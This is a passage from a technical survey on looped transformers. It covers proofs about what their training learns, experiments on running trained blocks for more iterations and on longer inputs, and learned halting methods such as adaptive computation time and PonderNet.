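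They describe their result as an "algorithmic implicit bias" of gradient descent, which selects one of the many algorithms that could find a principal component. This seems too strong. For any positive ρ, the block already applies the power method to the matrix I + ρM, which has the same principal component as M. The starting weights and the symmetry of the data confine training to this family, so it cannot reach a different algorithm. In the experiments, ordinary training on 10,000 matrices produced the predicted weights, but it began from the same special starting point.

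The trained block works on any set of unit vectors, including sets unlike the training data. Extra iterations bring the result closer to the principal component, unless the starting vector is perpendicular to that component.

### When hard training examples favour a shortcut

Training a transformer on graph connectivity can produce either an algorithm or a shortcut. In *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity*, Ye, Fu and colleagues (2025) analyse a simplified, non-looped transformer with L separate layers. Each layer can triple the distance over which the network detects connections, so the network can be correct on every graph whose diameter (the largest shortest-path distance between connected vertices) is at most 3^L. They also prove that, with non-negative weights, any such network fails on some graph with diameter 3^L + 1.

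If the weights treat all vertices alike, they split into two parts. One part combines information only along edges and runs the correct algorithm. The other predicts that two vertices are connected if both have many edges, whether or not a path joins them. This shortcut often works on random graphs, but it fails when a graph has two separate clusters whose vertices all have many edges.

The training graphs determine which part grows. Training on a disconnected graph weakens the shortcut, because the shortcut predicts connections that do not exist. Training on a connected graph with a diameter above 3^L strengthens it, because the algorithm cannot reach far enough and only the shortcut can reduce the loss. Ye and colleagues prove that when the weakening effect is larger, training removes the shortcut completely.

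Ye and colleagues also trained standard two-layer transformers on random graphs with 20 vertices. The networks were almost perfect on new random graphs, but when tested on graphs made of two separate ten-vertex chains, they got almost none entirely right. The ends of each chain are nine edges apart, which is exactly the limit for two layers. When the training set excluded graphs with a diameter above nine, the networks also solved the chains. Training graphs can also be too easy. A one-layer network, whose limit is three, generalised best when the training set included graphs of diameter three but none above it.

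If search behaves similarly, training on problems that need more steps than the iteration budget allows would push a network towards heuristics. But Ye and colleagues' theorem covers only this task and this shortcut.

### One number that limits extrapolation

The looped block of Yang and colleagues has the same task. Its input is an N × N matrix P that describes one step of a random walk on a graph with N vertices. At each step, the walker stays put with probability at least one half and otherwise moves to a neighbour. After a very long walk, the walker is equally likely to be at any vertex of its connected component and is never outside it. The matrix of these final probabilities, Π, is the training target.

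The state H starts as P. Each iteration replaces it with HWHᵀHV and then rescales each row to sum to one. The block's only weights are the N × N matrices W and V, and it has no softmax, residual connection or feedforward network. Since H appears three times in the product, each iteration triples the length of the walk.

Yang and colleagues start training from weights that treat all vertices alike, and they assume that the numbering of the vertices is random. Training then keeps the weights in this form, and the output after t iterations depends on a single number γ:

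H(t) = s·P^(3^t) + (1 − s)·E, where s = γ^((3^t − 1)/2).

Every entry of E is 1/N, so E contains no information about the graph, and s is the share of the graph signal that remains. When γ is below 1, the signal fades faster with each iteration, because the exponent is 1, 4, 13, 40 and 121 after the first five.

The value of γ that training reaches depends on how far the walk still is from finished after K iterations. Let δ be the average squared difference between P^(3^K) and Π, and let κ be the average number of components in a training graph, minus one. The loss is then

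½·[κ(1 − s)² + δs²].

The first term penalises weakening the signal that tells components apart, and the second penalises retaining the unfinished walk's errors. The loss is lowest at s = κ/(κ + δ), so

γ* = (1 + δ/κ)^(−2/(3^K − 1)).

Yang and colleagues prove that training converges to this value exponentially fast.

A fixed rule then turns the output into yes-or-no answers. It calls vertices i and j connected if H_ij/√(H_ii·H_jj) exceeds a threshold, which is 1/2 in the experiments. Let m be the size of the test graph's largest component and r the largest eigenvalue of P below 1. With this threshold, every answer is correct if the number of iterations T satisfies

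log₃(ln(3m)/(−ln r)) < T < log₃(1 + (3^K − 1)·ln(1 + N/m)/ln(1 + δ/κ)).

The lower limit on the number of iterations is the time the walk needs to spread through the largest component. It depends only on the test graph and the threshold, and it is high for long paths, where r is close to 1. With too few iterations, the network may miss connections between distant vertices. The upper limit exists because the signal fades. As E comes to dominate, all entries of H become more alike, until vertices in different components also score above the threshold and the network wrongly labels them as connected. A connected graph has only one component, so it needs no upper limit.

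For K = 2 and δ/κ = 0.1, γ* = 1.1^(−1/4), or about 0.976. The table shows what happens when this block runs for longer on a graph with four components of equal size. The last column gives the values for a walk that has already spread evenly through each component.

| Iterations | Length of walk | Graph signal remaining | Score for two unconnected vertices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (as in training) | 9 | 0.91 | 0.02 |
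| 3 | 27 | 0.73 | 0.08 |
| 4 | 81 | 0.39 | 0.28 |
| 5 | 243 | 0.06 | 0.81 |

After four iterations, more than half of the signal is gone, but the answers for unconnected pairs are still correct. After five, those answers are all wrong. Damping of about 2% in the first iteration is therefore enough to limit the block to twice its training depth.

The demonstration with 16-vertex paths, described earlier, uses K = 3. The training graph consists of eight separate four-vertex paths and the test graph of two separate 16-vertex paths, so both have 32 vertices. By the formula, the window runs from about 5.5 to about 10.7 iterations, so a fully trained block should succeed with six to ten. Yang and colleagues do report success at six, but they report failure beyond that. Either they mean much larger numbers of iterations, or training stopped slightly short of the optimum. A tiny shortfall would be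 enough, since the optimal γ is about 0.99998 and at 0.998 the block would already fail at seven iterations.

More training iterations widen the window because they leave a smaller error δ. Yang and colleagues confirmed this on random graphs with 128 vertices, where accuracy rose and then fell as test iterations increased. The networks also succeeded at some depths outside the guaranteed window. In the limit of very long paths, if K is just large enough for training paths of length L, the block can solve paths of length almost L². One more training iteration raises this to almost L⁴.

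The test graphs must have the same number of vertices as the training graphs, though, because W and V are N × N matrices. The theorem therefore concerns longer computations in a fixed amount of memory.

Training with more iterations can also fail to get started. From a starting γ of about 0.96, networks trained with up to four iterations reached the optimum, but those with six or eight hardly improved with the same amount of computation. At this γ, the share of the signal that remains is 0.2 after four iterations, about 0.0000004 after six and about 10^(−58) after eight, so six or eight iterations leave almost no gradient to learn from. With ten times more computation, six iterations worked well, but eight still did not. Starting from a γ of about 0.999 solved the problem. So even when training provably ends at the best solution, it can fail to get there in practice.

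### Assumptions behind the training proofs

In all these proofs, the researchers knew a good algorithm in advance and chose a network in which one layer can perform one step of it. The starting weights, or restrictions on the weights, leave only a handful of quantities for training to adjust. This makes the mathematics tractable but removes most of the difficulty of finding an algorithm. Real networks start from random weights without these symmetries and learn from limited data. None of the convergence theorems gives a number of training examples that would be enough.

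The analysed transformer blocks have neither the feedforward network nor the softmax that the hand-built processors need for branching and memory lookup. The proofs therefore do not cover the operations that a general search program would need most.

No network in these proofs learns when to stop. The number of iterations is fixed during training, and a person chooses it after training. For Yang and colleagues' block, the right number depends on the graph, and a wrong one produces wrong answers. But they show that one number, calculated from the training problem, can work for all test graphs up to a certain difficulty.

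Gradient descent is the algorithm in these proofs that comes closest to internal search. The network stores its errors on the examples and reduces them step by step, so it is optimising in a broad sense. But it improves a single guess for a fixed number of steps and never compares alternatives. None of these theorems shows that training finds an open-ended search.

### Small weights and short programs

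A general preference for short programs might lead training to favour search, even without a proof for any specific task. Developers usually train networks with weight decay, which pulls every weight towards zero. *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity* shows that small weights and short programs are closely related in looped networks that gain a token at each iteration.

The paper assumes that every weight is a whole multiple of some fixed smallest value. It measures the size of a network by adding up the absolute values of the weights, each raised to a fixed power, in units where a weight of the smallest value counts as one. If K is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes a function, known as its Kolmogorov complexity, the smallest network for that function has a size of about

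K/log₂ K.

The ratio between the two sides approaches one as K grows. For a program of one million bits, the formula gives about 50,000.

The proof converts networks into programs and programs into networks. A list of a network's nonzero weights and their locations describes the network. Each location takes roughly log n bits, where n is the number of nonzero weights, so a small network yields a short program. To convert a program into a network, the proof stores the program in the pattern of zero and nonzero weights, which can hold about log n bits per nonzero weight. A small circuit reads the program into the growing context, and the rest of the network runs it as a universal computer would.

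It follows that, with weight decay at the right strength, the network that minimizes the sum of training loss and weight penalty is asymptotically as good as the best trade-off between fitting the data and keeping the program short.

Search programs can be very short. A program that tries every assignment of a logical formula stays the same length however many variables the formula has, while a table of answers grows with every formula it covers. Kolmogorov complexity also ignores running time, so if a slow exhaustive search and a fast solver gave the same answers, a pure preference for short programs would select whichever took less code. That might well be the search. This supports what Hubinger and colleagues expect, that pressure towards compact models favours search.

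The theorem proves less than that, because it sets no limit on running time or memory. In practice, a network that ran out of iterations partway through a search would give wrong answers, and its small weights would not offset those errors. The preference also extends to any short program that fits the training data, and many of these perform no search. For example, the program that solves graph connectivity by repeated doubling is short.

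The formula is also accurate only for very long programs. A basic search routine might take a few hundred bits, and at that length the overhead of the circuits that read and run the program could easily exceed the difference between two rival programs. The result is therefore more useful for comparing large tables with compact rules than for comparing one compact rule with another.

The theorem describes the best possible network but does not establish whether gradient descent finds it. The paper also considers very wide networks whose weights are drawn independently from the same distribution. If the expected number of nonzero weights grows without limit as the networks get wider, almost none of them have small total weights. If that number stays finite, almost none ever produce any output. Random weights of this kind therefore do not favor short, working programs as weight decay does, and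 a proof that training finds such programs would have to be based on the dynamics of gradient descent.

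## Experiments that train small looped networks and run them longer

The training proofs cover simplified blocks with a few trainable parameters. Experiments can train complete networks from random weights, but they cover only the tasks and sizes tested. The studies in this section train a small looped network on easy problems and test it on harder ones. Some test length generalization, meaning correct answers on inputs longer than any in training. Others test depth extrapolation, meaning that a trained block still works when run for more iterations than in training. Many tasks require both.

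### Strings of 400 digits

In an early test of this kind, the 2018 addition test mentioned above, Dehghani and colleagues trained the Universal Transformer on strings of 40 digits and tested it on strings of 400. They also tested copying and reversing at the same lengths. The table gives the share of test strings that each network got entirely right. An LSTM is an older recurrent network that reads one symbol at a time.

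| Network | Copying | Reversing | Adding |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 9% | 11% | 0% |
| Ordinary transformer | 3% | 6% | 0% |
| Universal Transformer | 35% | 46% | 2% |
| Neural GPU, with a special curriculum | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The Universal Transformer got 91% of individual digits right when copying, but only 34% when adding. Its copying errors must have been concentrated in some of the strings, because errors scattered at random would have left almost no 400-digit string entirely correct.

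These results are now mainly of historical interest. Copying longer strings does not require more sequential steps, so the failures probably came from trouble locating positions, not from too few iterations. Dehghani and colleagues had tried to prevent this trouble by starting the position numbers at a random offset during training. They report one score per task, which does not show whether more iterations would have helped.

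### Mazes, prefix sums and chess puzzles

Schwarzschild, Borgnia and colleagues (2021), in *Can You Learn an Algorithm?*, varied the number of iterations after training. Their networks loop a block of four convolutional layers, which, like the Neural GPU's, connect only neighbouring cells. They have no attention or positional codes and can process a grid of any size. Good results with these networks therefore may not carry over to looped transformers, for which positions are a common source of failure on long inputs.

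The networks learned three tasks, and an answer counted only if all of it was right:

- Prefix sums: for each position in a string of bits, output 1 if the number of ones so far is odd. The string 1011 becomes 1101.
- Mazes: mark the route from the start to the goal.
- Chess puzzles: mark the two squares between which the best next move takes a piece.

Schwarzschild and colleagues trained networks to compute prefix sums on 32-bit strings and tested them on strings of 40 and 44 bits. With the same number of iterations as in training (9, 10 or 11), the looped networks solved 25% to 35% of the 40-bit strings, while networks of equal depth with separate layers solved 22% to 25%. Running the looped networks for more iterations raised their accuracy on the longer strings above 90%. Even with 132 to 528 layers, the networks with separate layers solved at most 53% of the 40-bit strings and 27% of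 the 44-bit strings.

The extra iterations did more than carry information further along the string. A network with nine iterations has 40 layers, and each layer passes information one position along, so the 40th output could already depend on the first bit. However, training on prefix sums was unstable, and Schwarzschild and colleagues kept only networks that reached 100% accuracy on the training data.

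Networks trained on 9 × 9 mazes with 20 iterations solved about half of the 13 × 13 test mazes, and over 70% when run for five more iterations. For chess, networks were trained on 600,000 puzzles rated below 1,385 and tested on 100,000 puzzles with higher ratings. More iterations improved their results modestly.

The experimenters fixed the number of iterations in training and the maximum number in testing. They took the answer from the iteration with the highest confidence, which partly protects against errors from running a network too long. One maze network, trained with six iterations, produced the correct route at iterations seven and eight but got a few pixels wrong at the ninth.

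### Overthinking and two repairs

*End-to-end Algorithm Synthesis with Recurrent Networks* (Bansal, Emam and colleagues, 2022) calls this kind of deterioration "overthinking". It had limited the earlier networks to problems only slightly larger than those they were trained on, such as 13 × 13 mazes after training on 9 × 9 ones. The theorem on the connectivity block describes one possible cause, in which each iteration slightly damps the signal and the damping compounds.

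Their first repair is input injection, which they call recall. It lets the network restore anything that earlier iterations have damaged. The other repair is a training method called progressive training. If m is the largest number of iterations used in training, each update works as follows:

1. Choose a random number n from 0 to m − 1, and run the block n times without tracking gradients.
2. Choose a random number k from 1 to m − n, and run the block k more times.
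3. Compare the answer with the correct one, and adjust the weights using only the last k iterations.

With n = 12 and k = 5, for example, the network has to take the state after 12 iterations, including any errors, and improve it in 5 more. The random starting point also discourages behaviour tied to a particular iteration, such as an operation that happens only at the fifth. A weight α divides the training loss between this objective and the usual one, which is computed on a full run of m iterations. For prefix sums, Bansal and colleagues set α to 1, so they used only progressive training.

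With both repairs and m = 30, networks trained on 32-bit strings could compute prefix sums of 512 bits. Networks trained on 9 × 9 mazes solved 59 × 59 mazes, which have 43 times as many cells. They also had a high success rate on 201 × 201 mazes, which have about 500 times as many cells as the training mazes. Bansal and colleagues report that the repaired networks settle into a stable state and can run for thousands of iterations without losing the answer. These networks are also convolutional.

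### Why a loop needs its input again

Labovich (2026), in *Stability and Generalization in Looped Transformers*, explains the repairs in terms of fixed points. A fixed point is a state that another iteration leaves unchanged, so a network that reaches one with the right answer can run indefinitely without losing that answer. The fixed point has to attract nearby states, or small rounding errors would push the network away from it. It also has to depend on the input. Suitable weights should fill a broad region, so that training can find them easily.

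A one-number example shows why injecting the input at every iteration matters. Suppose the state is a number x and each iteration halves it. The state approaches 0 from any starting value, so if the input is used only as the starting value, its effect disappears. If each iteration instead replaces x with 0.5x + u, where u is the input, the state approaches 2u from any starting value. Errors in the state still shrink toward 0, but the result now depends on the input.

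For a full network, let J be the matrix of derivatives of the block's output with respect to the state, and B the matrix of derivatives with respect to the injected input, both taken at the fixed point. The fixed point attracts nearby states if all the eigenvalues of J are smaller than 1 in size. A small change in the input then moves the fixed point by that change multiplied by

(I − J)⁻¹B.

In the example, J is 0.5 and B is 1, which gives 2.

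Labovich proves that without injection, under a mild assumption, almost every setting of the weights gives isolated fixed points. The network can then only end in one of a fixed list of states. Learning which state each input should lead to is also hard, because as the state approaches an attracting fixed point, the input's effect on it shrinks exponentially and the gradient stops carrying information about how the answer should depend on the input.

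The isolation of the fixed points is the weaker part of this argument, because a loop can have very many isolated fixed points. Each completed sudoku grid, for instance, could have its own, since there are only finitely many grids. The SUBLEQ machine of Giannou and colleagues has no injection, yet it halts correctly in a different state for each result, and its clean-up layer keeps each of those states fixed. Loops without injection can therefore express such computations, and the vanishing gradient better explains why training rarely finds them.

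Injection does not guarantee that J is small enough. Labovich finds that outer normalization, which rescales the state at the end of each sublayer, helps keep it small. In one sudoku network, the largest eigenvalue of J had magnitude 0.96. When Labovich removed the rescaling from the calculation at the same states, the magnitude rose to 5.59, and a fixed point with that value would repel nearby states.

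### Five hundred iterations

To test the theory, Labovich trained single-layer looped transformers with about a million parameters. Labovich used progressive training with at most 30 iterations, then ran the networks for 500 iterations on every test problem. The table gives the best average accuracy over ten training runs for each kind of network. The last column shows ordinary transformers with 15 separate layers and more than ten times as many parameters.

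| Task | Training problems | Test problems | Injection and outer normalization | Injection only | No injection | 15 separate layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prefix sums | 32 bits | 512 bits | 99.9% | 95.6% | 0% | not compared |
| Sudoku | easiest 80% | hardest 20% | 34.7% | 21.3% | 8.5% | 0.2% |
| Chess | rated below 1,600 | rated 1,600 to 2,000 | 41.3% | 36.8% | 17.2% | 40.5% |

The prefix-sum result is clear evidence of depth extrapolation in a transformer. Labovich limited attention to a window of five positions because the usual positional encoding failed on longer strings. Information can therefore move at most four positions per iteration, so the last of 512 outputs cannot depend on the first bit before iteration 128. That is more than four times the number of iterations used in training.

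This success depends heavily on the training settings. One design with injection and outer normalization averaged 99.5% on 512 bits at a learning rate of 0.0003, but only 19.5% at 0.001. The standard deviation at the higher rate was 40 points, which means a few runs did well while most failed.

On sudoku, the best looped network solved 57.8% of new puzzles from the easier group and 34.7% from the harder one. The 15-layer transformers solved less than 4% of even the easier puzzles. The cause of this gap is unclear, because the looped networks shared weights and were also far deeper, running for 500 iterations. On chess, the 15-layer transformers did about as well as the best looped ones, so hundreds of extra iterations brought little benefit.

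A looped network can settle into a stable state that is incorrect. Labovich checked for convergence on five puzzles per design. One design converged on four of the five but solved none of the hard puzzles, while the design with the best sudoku score converged on only two. This small sample suggests that fixed points better explain how a network keeps an answer than how it finds one. Labovich also treats the stability conditions as necessary but not sufficient.

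*DART* (2026) argues that generalizing from easy to hard problems is difficult in large part because invalid solutions outnumber valid ones. A sudoku puzzle, for example, has one correct grid and an enormous number of wrong ones. To address this, the paper changes the training method but not the recurrent architecture.

### Regression from examples in the input

Looped transformers can also learn to fit data given in the input, which is the task in the proofs about gradient descent. Liu Yang and colleagues studied this in *Looped Transformers Are Better at Learning Learning Algorithms* (2023), using linear functions, small neural networks and decision trees. Their looped networks performed about as well as ordinary transformers with less than a tenth of the parameters. But Labovich notes that their networks gave unpredictable outputs without injection, and that even stable networks with injection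 could fail on data unlike the training data.

*On the Role of Depth and Looping for In-Context Learning* (2024) proves that if the training data are spread widely enough, a linear looped transformer at its lowest possible training loss stays accurate on many other distributions within the same range. A transformer with separate layers can instead overfit to the distribution it was trained on.

A small calculation shows how this can happen. In one dimension, a gradient step of size a multiplies the error by 1 − aλ, where λ measures how spread out the inputs are. Suppose λ is either 1 or 4 in training, and each network takes two steps. Separate layers can use step sizes of 1 and 0.25, while a loop must use the same size twice, such as 0.4. The table shows how much of the original error remains.

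| Spread λ | Separate layers | Loop |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (in training) | 0% | 36% |
| 2.5 | 56% | 0% |
| 4 (in training) | 0% | 36% |
| 6 | 250% | 196% |

The network with separate layers fits the training data perfectly but does poorly between the training points. The loop fits the training data less closely, but it leaves at most 36% of the error anywhere between 1 and 4. Beyond that range, both networks can increase the error, and running the loop for more iterations would increase it further.

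### Telling the network how many steps to take

Bansal and colleagues trained their networks with random numbers of iterations, as did Labovich. *Looped Transformers for Length Generalization*, by Fan and colleagues (2025), instead matches the number of iterations to each training example. Its networks generalized to longer inputs on tasks such as parity and binary addition.

Fan and colleagues describe suitable tasks using RASP-L, a small programming language for operations that transformers can perform in one pass and tend to learn in a form that works at any length. A task has an n-RASP-L program if repeating one RASP-L program solves it and the number of repetitions depends only on the input length n. For example, a network can find the parity of n bits in n steps by combining one more bit with the running result at each step.

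This training method gives the network no examples of the intermediate steps, but it reveals how many there are. Kohli, Parthasarathy and colleagues (2026), in *Loop, Think, & Generalize*, object that the number of steps is usually unavailable outside simple algorithmic tasks. It would be hard to supply for a search, because two inputs of the same length may require very different numbers of attempts.

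Other experiments on iterative tasks do not test depth extrapolation. Merrill and Sabharwal made their depth measurements on regular languages with ordinary transformers, whose depth is fixed after training. Saunshi and colleagues looped their networks a fixed number of times.

### Following chains of facts

Kohli and colleagues trained looped transformers without giving them the number of iterations each question needed. The questions resemble "Who is the spouse of the performer of *Imagine*?", which requires two facts in sequence, or two hops. The facts are not in the question, so the network has to store them in its weights.

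In the main experiment, ten relations link 200 invented entities. A k-hop question consists of one entity and a list of k relations, and the answer is the entity reached by following the relations in order. The network loops a block of four layers without input injection. Training starts with single facts and two-hop questions, and adds questions with one more hop whenever accuracy on new questions reaches 95%.

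Training used either a fixed number of iterations, from one to eight, or a random number between two and eight for each batch. A network trained with six iterations learned to answer questions of up to 13 hops, and could answer questions of up to 17 hops when run longer. A network trained with eight learned up to 16 hops and could answer up to 24 when run longer. Networks trained with four iterations or fewer did no better when run longer.

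These figures mix two effects, because the networks with more iterations were also trained on harder questions. Kohli and colleagues therefore trained another set of networks on questions of at most 12 hops. Networks trained with six iterations reached 14 hops in testing, while those trained with eight, or with random numbers of iterations, reached 19. Random numbers did help when the training questions kept getting harder, and those networks learned chains of more than 20 hops.

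The random-iteration network in the main experiment stopped improving after about 15 iterations. For every network, the score of the correct answer relative to its closest competitor rose at first and then declined. The decline was slower with random iteration numbers, but input injection did not prevent it, unlike on mazes. This may be because injection restores the question but not the information about which entity the network has reached so far, which the network also needs.

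The starting weights also mattered. Kohli and colleagues set some of them to zero so that the block initially left its input unchanged. When they used ordinary random weights instead, in five runs with five iterations, three networks overthought to varying degrees. The other two did not, but one of them gained nothing from extra iterations.

A separate experiment with two-hop questions showed a benefit of sharing weights that does not depend on running the network for longer. Some facts appeared in training only on their own, never as part of a two-hop question. An ordinary transformer could not combine these facts, because nothing in training caused it to store them in the later layers, where it looks up the second hop. A looped transformer uses the same layers for both hops and learned to combine the facts, but only long after it had memorised the training questions.

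### An 80-hop result that turned out to be a shortcut

An earlier version of the main experiment seemed far more impressive, because networks trained on questions of up to 40 hops were highly accurate at 80 hops. Kohli and colleagues investigated with activation patching, which replaces part of a network's internal state with the corresponding part from another question and measures the effect on the answer. In a 60-hop question, only changes near the end of the list of relations had much effect.

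The networks had learned to guess the answer from the last few relations. In that version of the task, a relation could lead from several entities to the same one, so chains from different starting points tended to merge. After many hops, the last few relations almost determined the final entity. Kohli and colleagues removed this shortcut by making every relation a permutation, so that no relation leads from two entities to the same one. A network then has to know where the chain started and follow every hop.

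Judged by accuracy alone, the shortcut even looked like better generalization than the real procedure, since it worked just as well at any length.

### Which of these tasks need search

Prefix sums and mazes gave the largest increases in problem size. In both cases, the successful networks used input injection, were trained with random numbers of iterations, and passed information only between nearby positions. Passing information locally makes it easier to apply the same rule at any length, but it also makes these tasks unusually favourable, because both can be solved by working from neighbour to neighbour.

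Neither running parity nor these mazes require search. Running parity takes one pass along the string. The maze generator that Schwarzschild and colleagues describe starts with walls everywhere and opens passages as it visits new cells. This normally leaves exactly one route between any two cells, so filling in dead ends is enough to find it. Success on 201 × 201 mazes therefore shows that a learned procedure can run reliably for a very long time, but not that it chooses between candidates.

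The questions about chains of facts also specify every step, so there is only one path to follow and no need to search. Regression by gradient descent does not involve search either.

The chess experiments are weak evidence that looped networks perform search, as chess programs normally do. Predicting one move may require mainly pattern recognition, and Labovich's 15-layer transformers matched the looped ones.

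Sudoku is the best candidate. Labovich measured difficulty by how often a conventional solver had to backtrack, or undo a guessed digit. The hard puzzles required more than 38 backtracks, and the best looped transformers solved about a third of them. However, the number of backtracks depends on the solver. One with stronger rules of deduction might need far fewer guesses, and a network might instead gradually adjust the whole grid until it fits the rules.

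If the network is searching, puzzles with more backtracks should take more iterations. Labovich's accuracy scores cannot test this, because the network ran for 500 iterations on every puzzle. The boards also stayed the same size, so the results do not show whether a learned search could handle a problem with more cells to fill.

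## Experiments on learning when to stop

Labovich ran every sudoku network for 500 iterations, but a search that stops when it finds a solution would need a different number of iterations for each puzzle. Since 2016, researchers have trained networks to stop on their own, mostly to save computation.

### Three meanings of halting

In this literature, the word "halting" can refer to any of three things:

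- **Reaching a final state.** A Turing machine halts when its program arrives at a designated final state. Whatever is on the tape at that moment is the output by definition, even if the program has a bug.
- **Saving computation.** A halting gate is a small trained subnetwork that estimates whether further iterations are worth their cost.
- **Checking the answer.** A correctness check tests a candidate against the conditions it has to meet. For a completed sudoku grid, it tests that no row, column or box repeats a digit.

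A gate can be right to stop even when the network's answer is wrong. *Adaptive Computation Time for Recurrent Neural Networks* (Graves, 2016) describes an experiment on Wikipedia text in which a network took no extra steps on random ID numbers. The network predicted them poorly, but more computation would not have helped.

Open-ended search needs a correctness check and a stopping rule that depends on the result. Loom's Sudoku program has both. A trained gate could stop a search in the same way if the network contained a check and the gate took the result as input. The training methods below reward stopping where the answer tends to be good, but they do not require such a check.

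No gate can always stop after the smallest sufficient number of steps, because, as Graves notes, finding that number would amount to solving the halting problem. Halting is decidable in principle for a deterministic loop with finite precision and a fixed number of rows, but there are so many possible states that this is of little practical use.

### Adaptive computation time

Most halting gates descend from Graves's method, adaptive computation time. It lets a recurrent network process each input several times before moving on to the next:

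1. After each step, a halting unit turns the network's state into a stopping probability between 0 and 1.
2. The network adds this probability to a running sum.
3. It stops at the first step where the sum reaches a threshold of 0.99. A threshold of exactly 1 would always require at least two steps.
4. The last step receives the remainder as its weight, which is 1 minus the sum of the earlier probabilities. Each earlier step's weight is its own stopping probability.
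5. The output is the weighted average of the outputs at all steps. The network averages its states in the same way.
6. Training adds a cost of τ × (number of steps + remainder) to the loss, where τ is a penalty that the experimenter chooses.
7. A hard cap ends the run if the sum has not reached the threshold. Graves set it to 100 steps in most experiments and to 20 for addition.

For example, stopping probabilities of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.6 end the run at the third step:

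| Step | Stopping probability | Running sum | Weight in the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 1.1 | 0.5 |

The penalty is τ × (3 + 0.5), or 3.5τ. If the outputs at the three steps were 10, 20 and 30, the final output would be 2 + 6 + 15 = 23, which the network did not produce at any step. Averaging makes sense if a mixture of two states represents something between them, but less so for a search, where mixing two failed candidates with a successful one may not give a valid answer. Graves expects the weight to concentrate on a single step during training, which would remove the problem.

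The cost includes the remainder because gradient descent needs a quantity that changes smoothly, and the number of steps does not. Raising the stopping probability at an early step shrinks the remainder and so lowers the cost. But the cost still jumps when the number of steps changes. If the first two stopping probabilities are 0.4 and 0.58, the network takes a third step and the cost is 3.02τ. If the second probability is 0.59 instead, the network stops after two steps and the cost is 2.6τ. Graves ignores these jumps when computing gradients.

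Graves also tried a cost based on the expected number of steps, treating each stopping probability as the chance of stopping at that step. The networks kept this cost low while running for many steps by setting the first probability just below the threshold and the next ones to zero. If the first probability is 0.98 and the next nonzero one is 0.9 at step 20, the expected number of steps is 0.98 × 1 + 0.018 × 20 = 1.34, although the network runs for 20. The last step has a weight of only 0.018, but the networks made its output vectors so large that they dominated the average.

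With the original penalty on running time, Graves's networks learned to adjust how long they ran. One task was to decide whether a vector of 64 entries contained an odd number of ones. Without the method, a small recurrent network had an error rate of almost 40%, compared with 50% for guessing. With penalties of 0.03 or less, the average error was below 5%, and in the more successful networks the number of steps grew roughly linearly with the number of relevant entries. On addition, the most efficient networks took about one more step for each extra digit.

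The results depended heavily on τ. The method sometimes wasted steps. Some networks took more than ten steps to evaluate a single logic gate. On sorting, the best networks cut the error from about 12% to 6% but used about nine times as much computation.

### The Universal Transformer's step counts

Dehghani and colleagues applied adaptive computation time to each position of the Universal Transformer separately. They tested this on bAbI, a set of questions about short artificial stories. Averaged over positions, the network took 2.3 steps on tasks that require one fact from the story, 3.1 on those that require two and 3.8 on those that require three. This is only weak evidence that the network makes one extra lookup for each extra fact, because the standard deviation for three-fact tasks was 2.2 steps and the stories in those tasks were also much longer. Many positions in these stories halted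 after one or two steps while a few continued, so the network seems to have used its steps selectively.

On LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, the network took 8.2 steps on average. Dehghani and colleagues therefore checked whether it did well simply because it ran for longer:

| Number of steps | Perplexity on LAMBADA | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 6, fixed | 319 | 17% |
| 8, fixed | 202 | 18% |
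| 9, fixed | 239 | 17% |
| Learned, 8.2 on average | 142 | 19% |

Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely words a model is choosing among, so lower is better. The learned rule lowered perplexity considerably, and the extra steps alone do not explain this. But accuracy rose by only one or two points, and halting slightly worsened machine translation. Dehghani and colleagues suggest that the gate acts partly as a regularizer, which discourages overfitting.

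Stopping each position separately has drawbacks for step-by-step problems. Ray Chowdhury and Caragea point out that in 4 × (5 + 6) − 7, the positions for 4 and 7 have to wait for the sum and then become active again, but a halted position can no longer change. Halting a position early does not shorten the run either, because the network continues until the last position has halted. Deciding separately for each position also creates more chances to stop too early.

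Their single test for when to stop processing the whole sequence uses the average of the vectors over all positions, taken before and after an iteration, so it can reflect what the latest iteration changed. They combine it with their gates for holding individual positions unchanged. On nested list operations, this network was 83% accurate on test problems similar to its training data, compared with 66% for their version of the Universal Transformer and 73% for an ordinary transformer. When they went back to halting each position separately, accuracy fell to 59%.

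None of this carried over to much longer problems. After training on expressions of at most 100 tokens, the new network scored 18% on expressions of 200 to 300 tokens. On those of 900 to 1,000 tokens it scored 10.5%, close to the 10% expected from guessing among ten digits. The network was free to use more iterations on longer expressions, but the learned gate was not enough for it to solve them.

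In the same study, with a cap of 40 iterations, one pass through the training examples took about five minutes with the learned stop and nine minutes without any halting mechanism. With a cap of 20, the learned stop made training no faster, since computing the gate also takes time.

### Stopping at random

*PonderNet* (Banino, Balaguer and Blundell, 2021) replaced the running sum with a probability of stopping. The gate value at each step is the probability that the network stops there, given that it has not stopped earlier. With the gate values from the earlier example, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.6, the network stops at the first step with probability 0.2, at the second with probability 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24, and at the third with probability 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.336. It continues past the third step with probability 0.224.

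In use, PonderNet draws a random number at each step to determine whether to stop, and returns only the answer from the step where it stops, so it doesn't blend different answers. During training, it computes the loss at every step and averages these losses, weighted by the stopping probabilities.

PonderNet adds a term to its training loss in place of an explicit penalty for each step. The term is β times the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far the stopping probabilities depart from a chosen geometric distribution. This distribution has a constant stopping probability λ at each step and an average of 1/λ steps. Banino and colleagues intend the term to encourage the network to try different running times.

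For a network that stops decisively, though, the term behaves much like a step cost. If the network is certain to stop at step n, the divergence is

−ln λ − (n − 1)·ln(1 − λ).

With λ = 0.1, this is 2.3 + 0.105(n − 1), so each further step adds about 0.105β to the penalty. The penalty is 3.3β for a run of 10 steps and about 108β for 1,000.

On the parity task, PonderNet was less sensitive to its settings than adaptive computation time. With a prior average of ten steps, it learned to use about three. It failed only with λ = 0.9, a prior average of roughly one step. In a harder test, Banino and colleagues trained on vectors with up to 48 nonzero entries and tested on vectors with 49 to 96. PonderNet was almost perfect and increased its running time to five steps, while adaptive computation time performed no better than chance. With up to 96 entries and only five steps, each step had to handle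 many entries at once.

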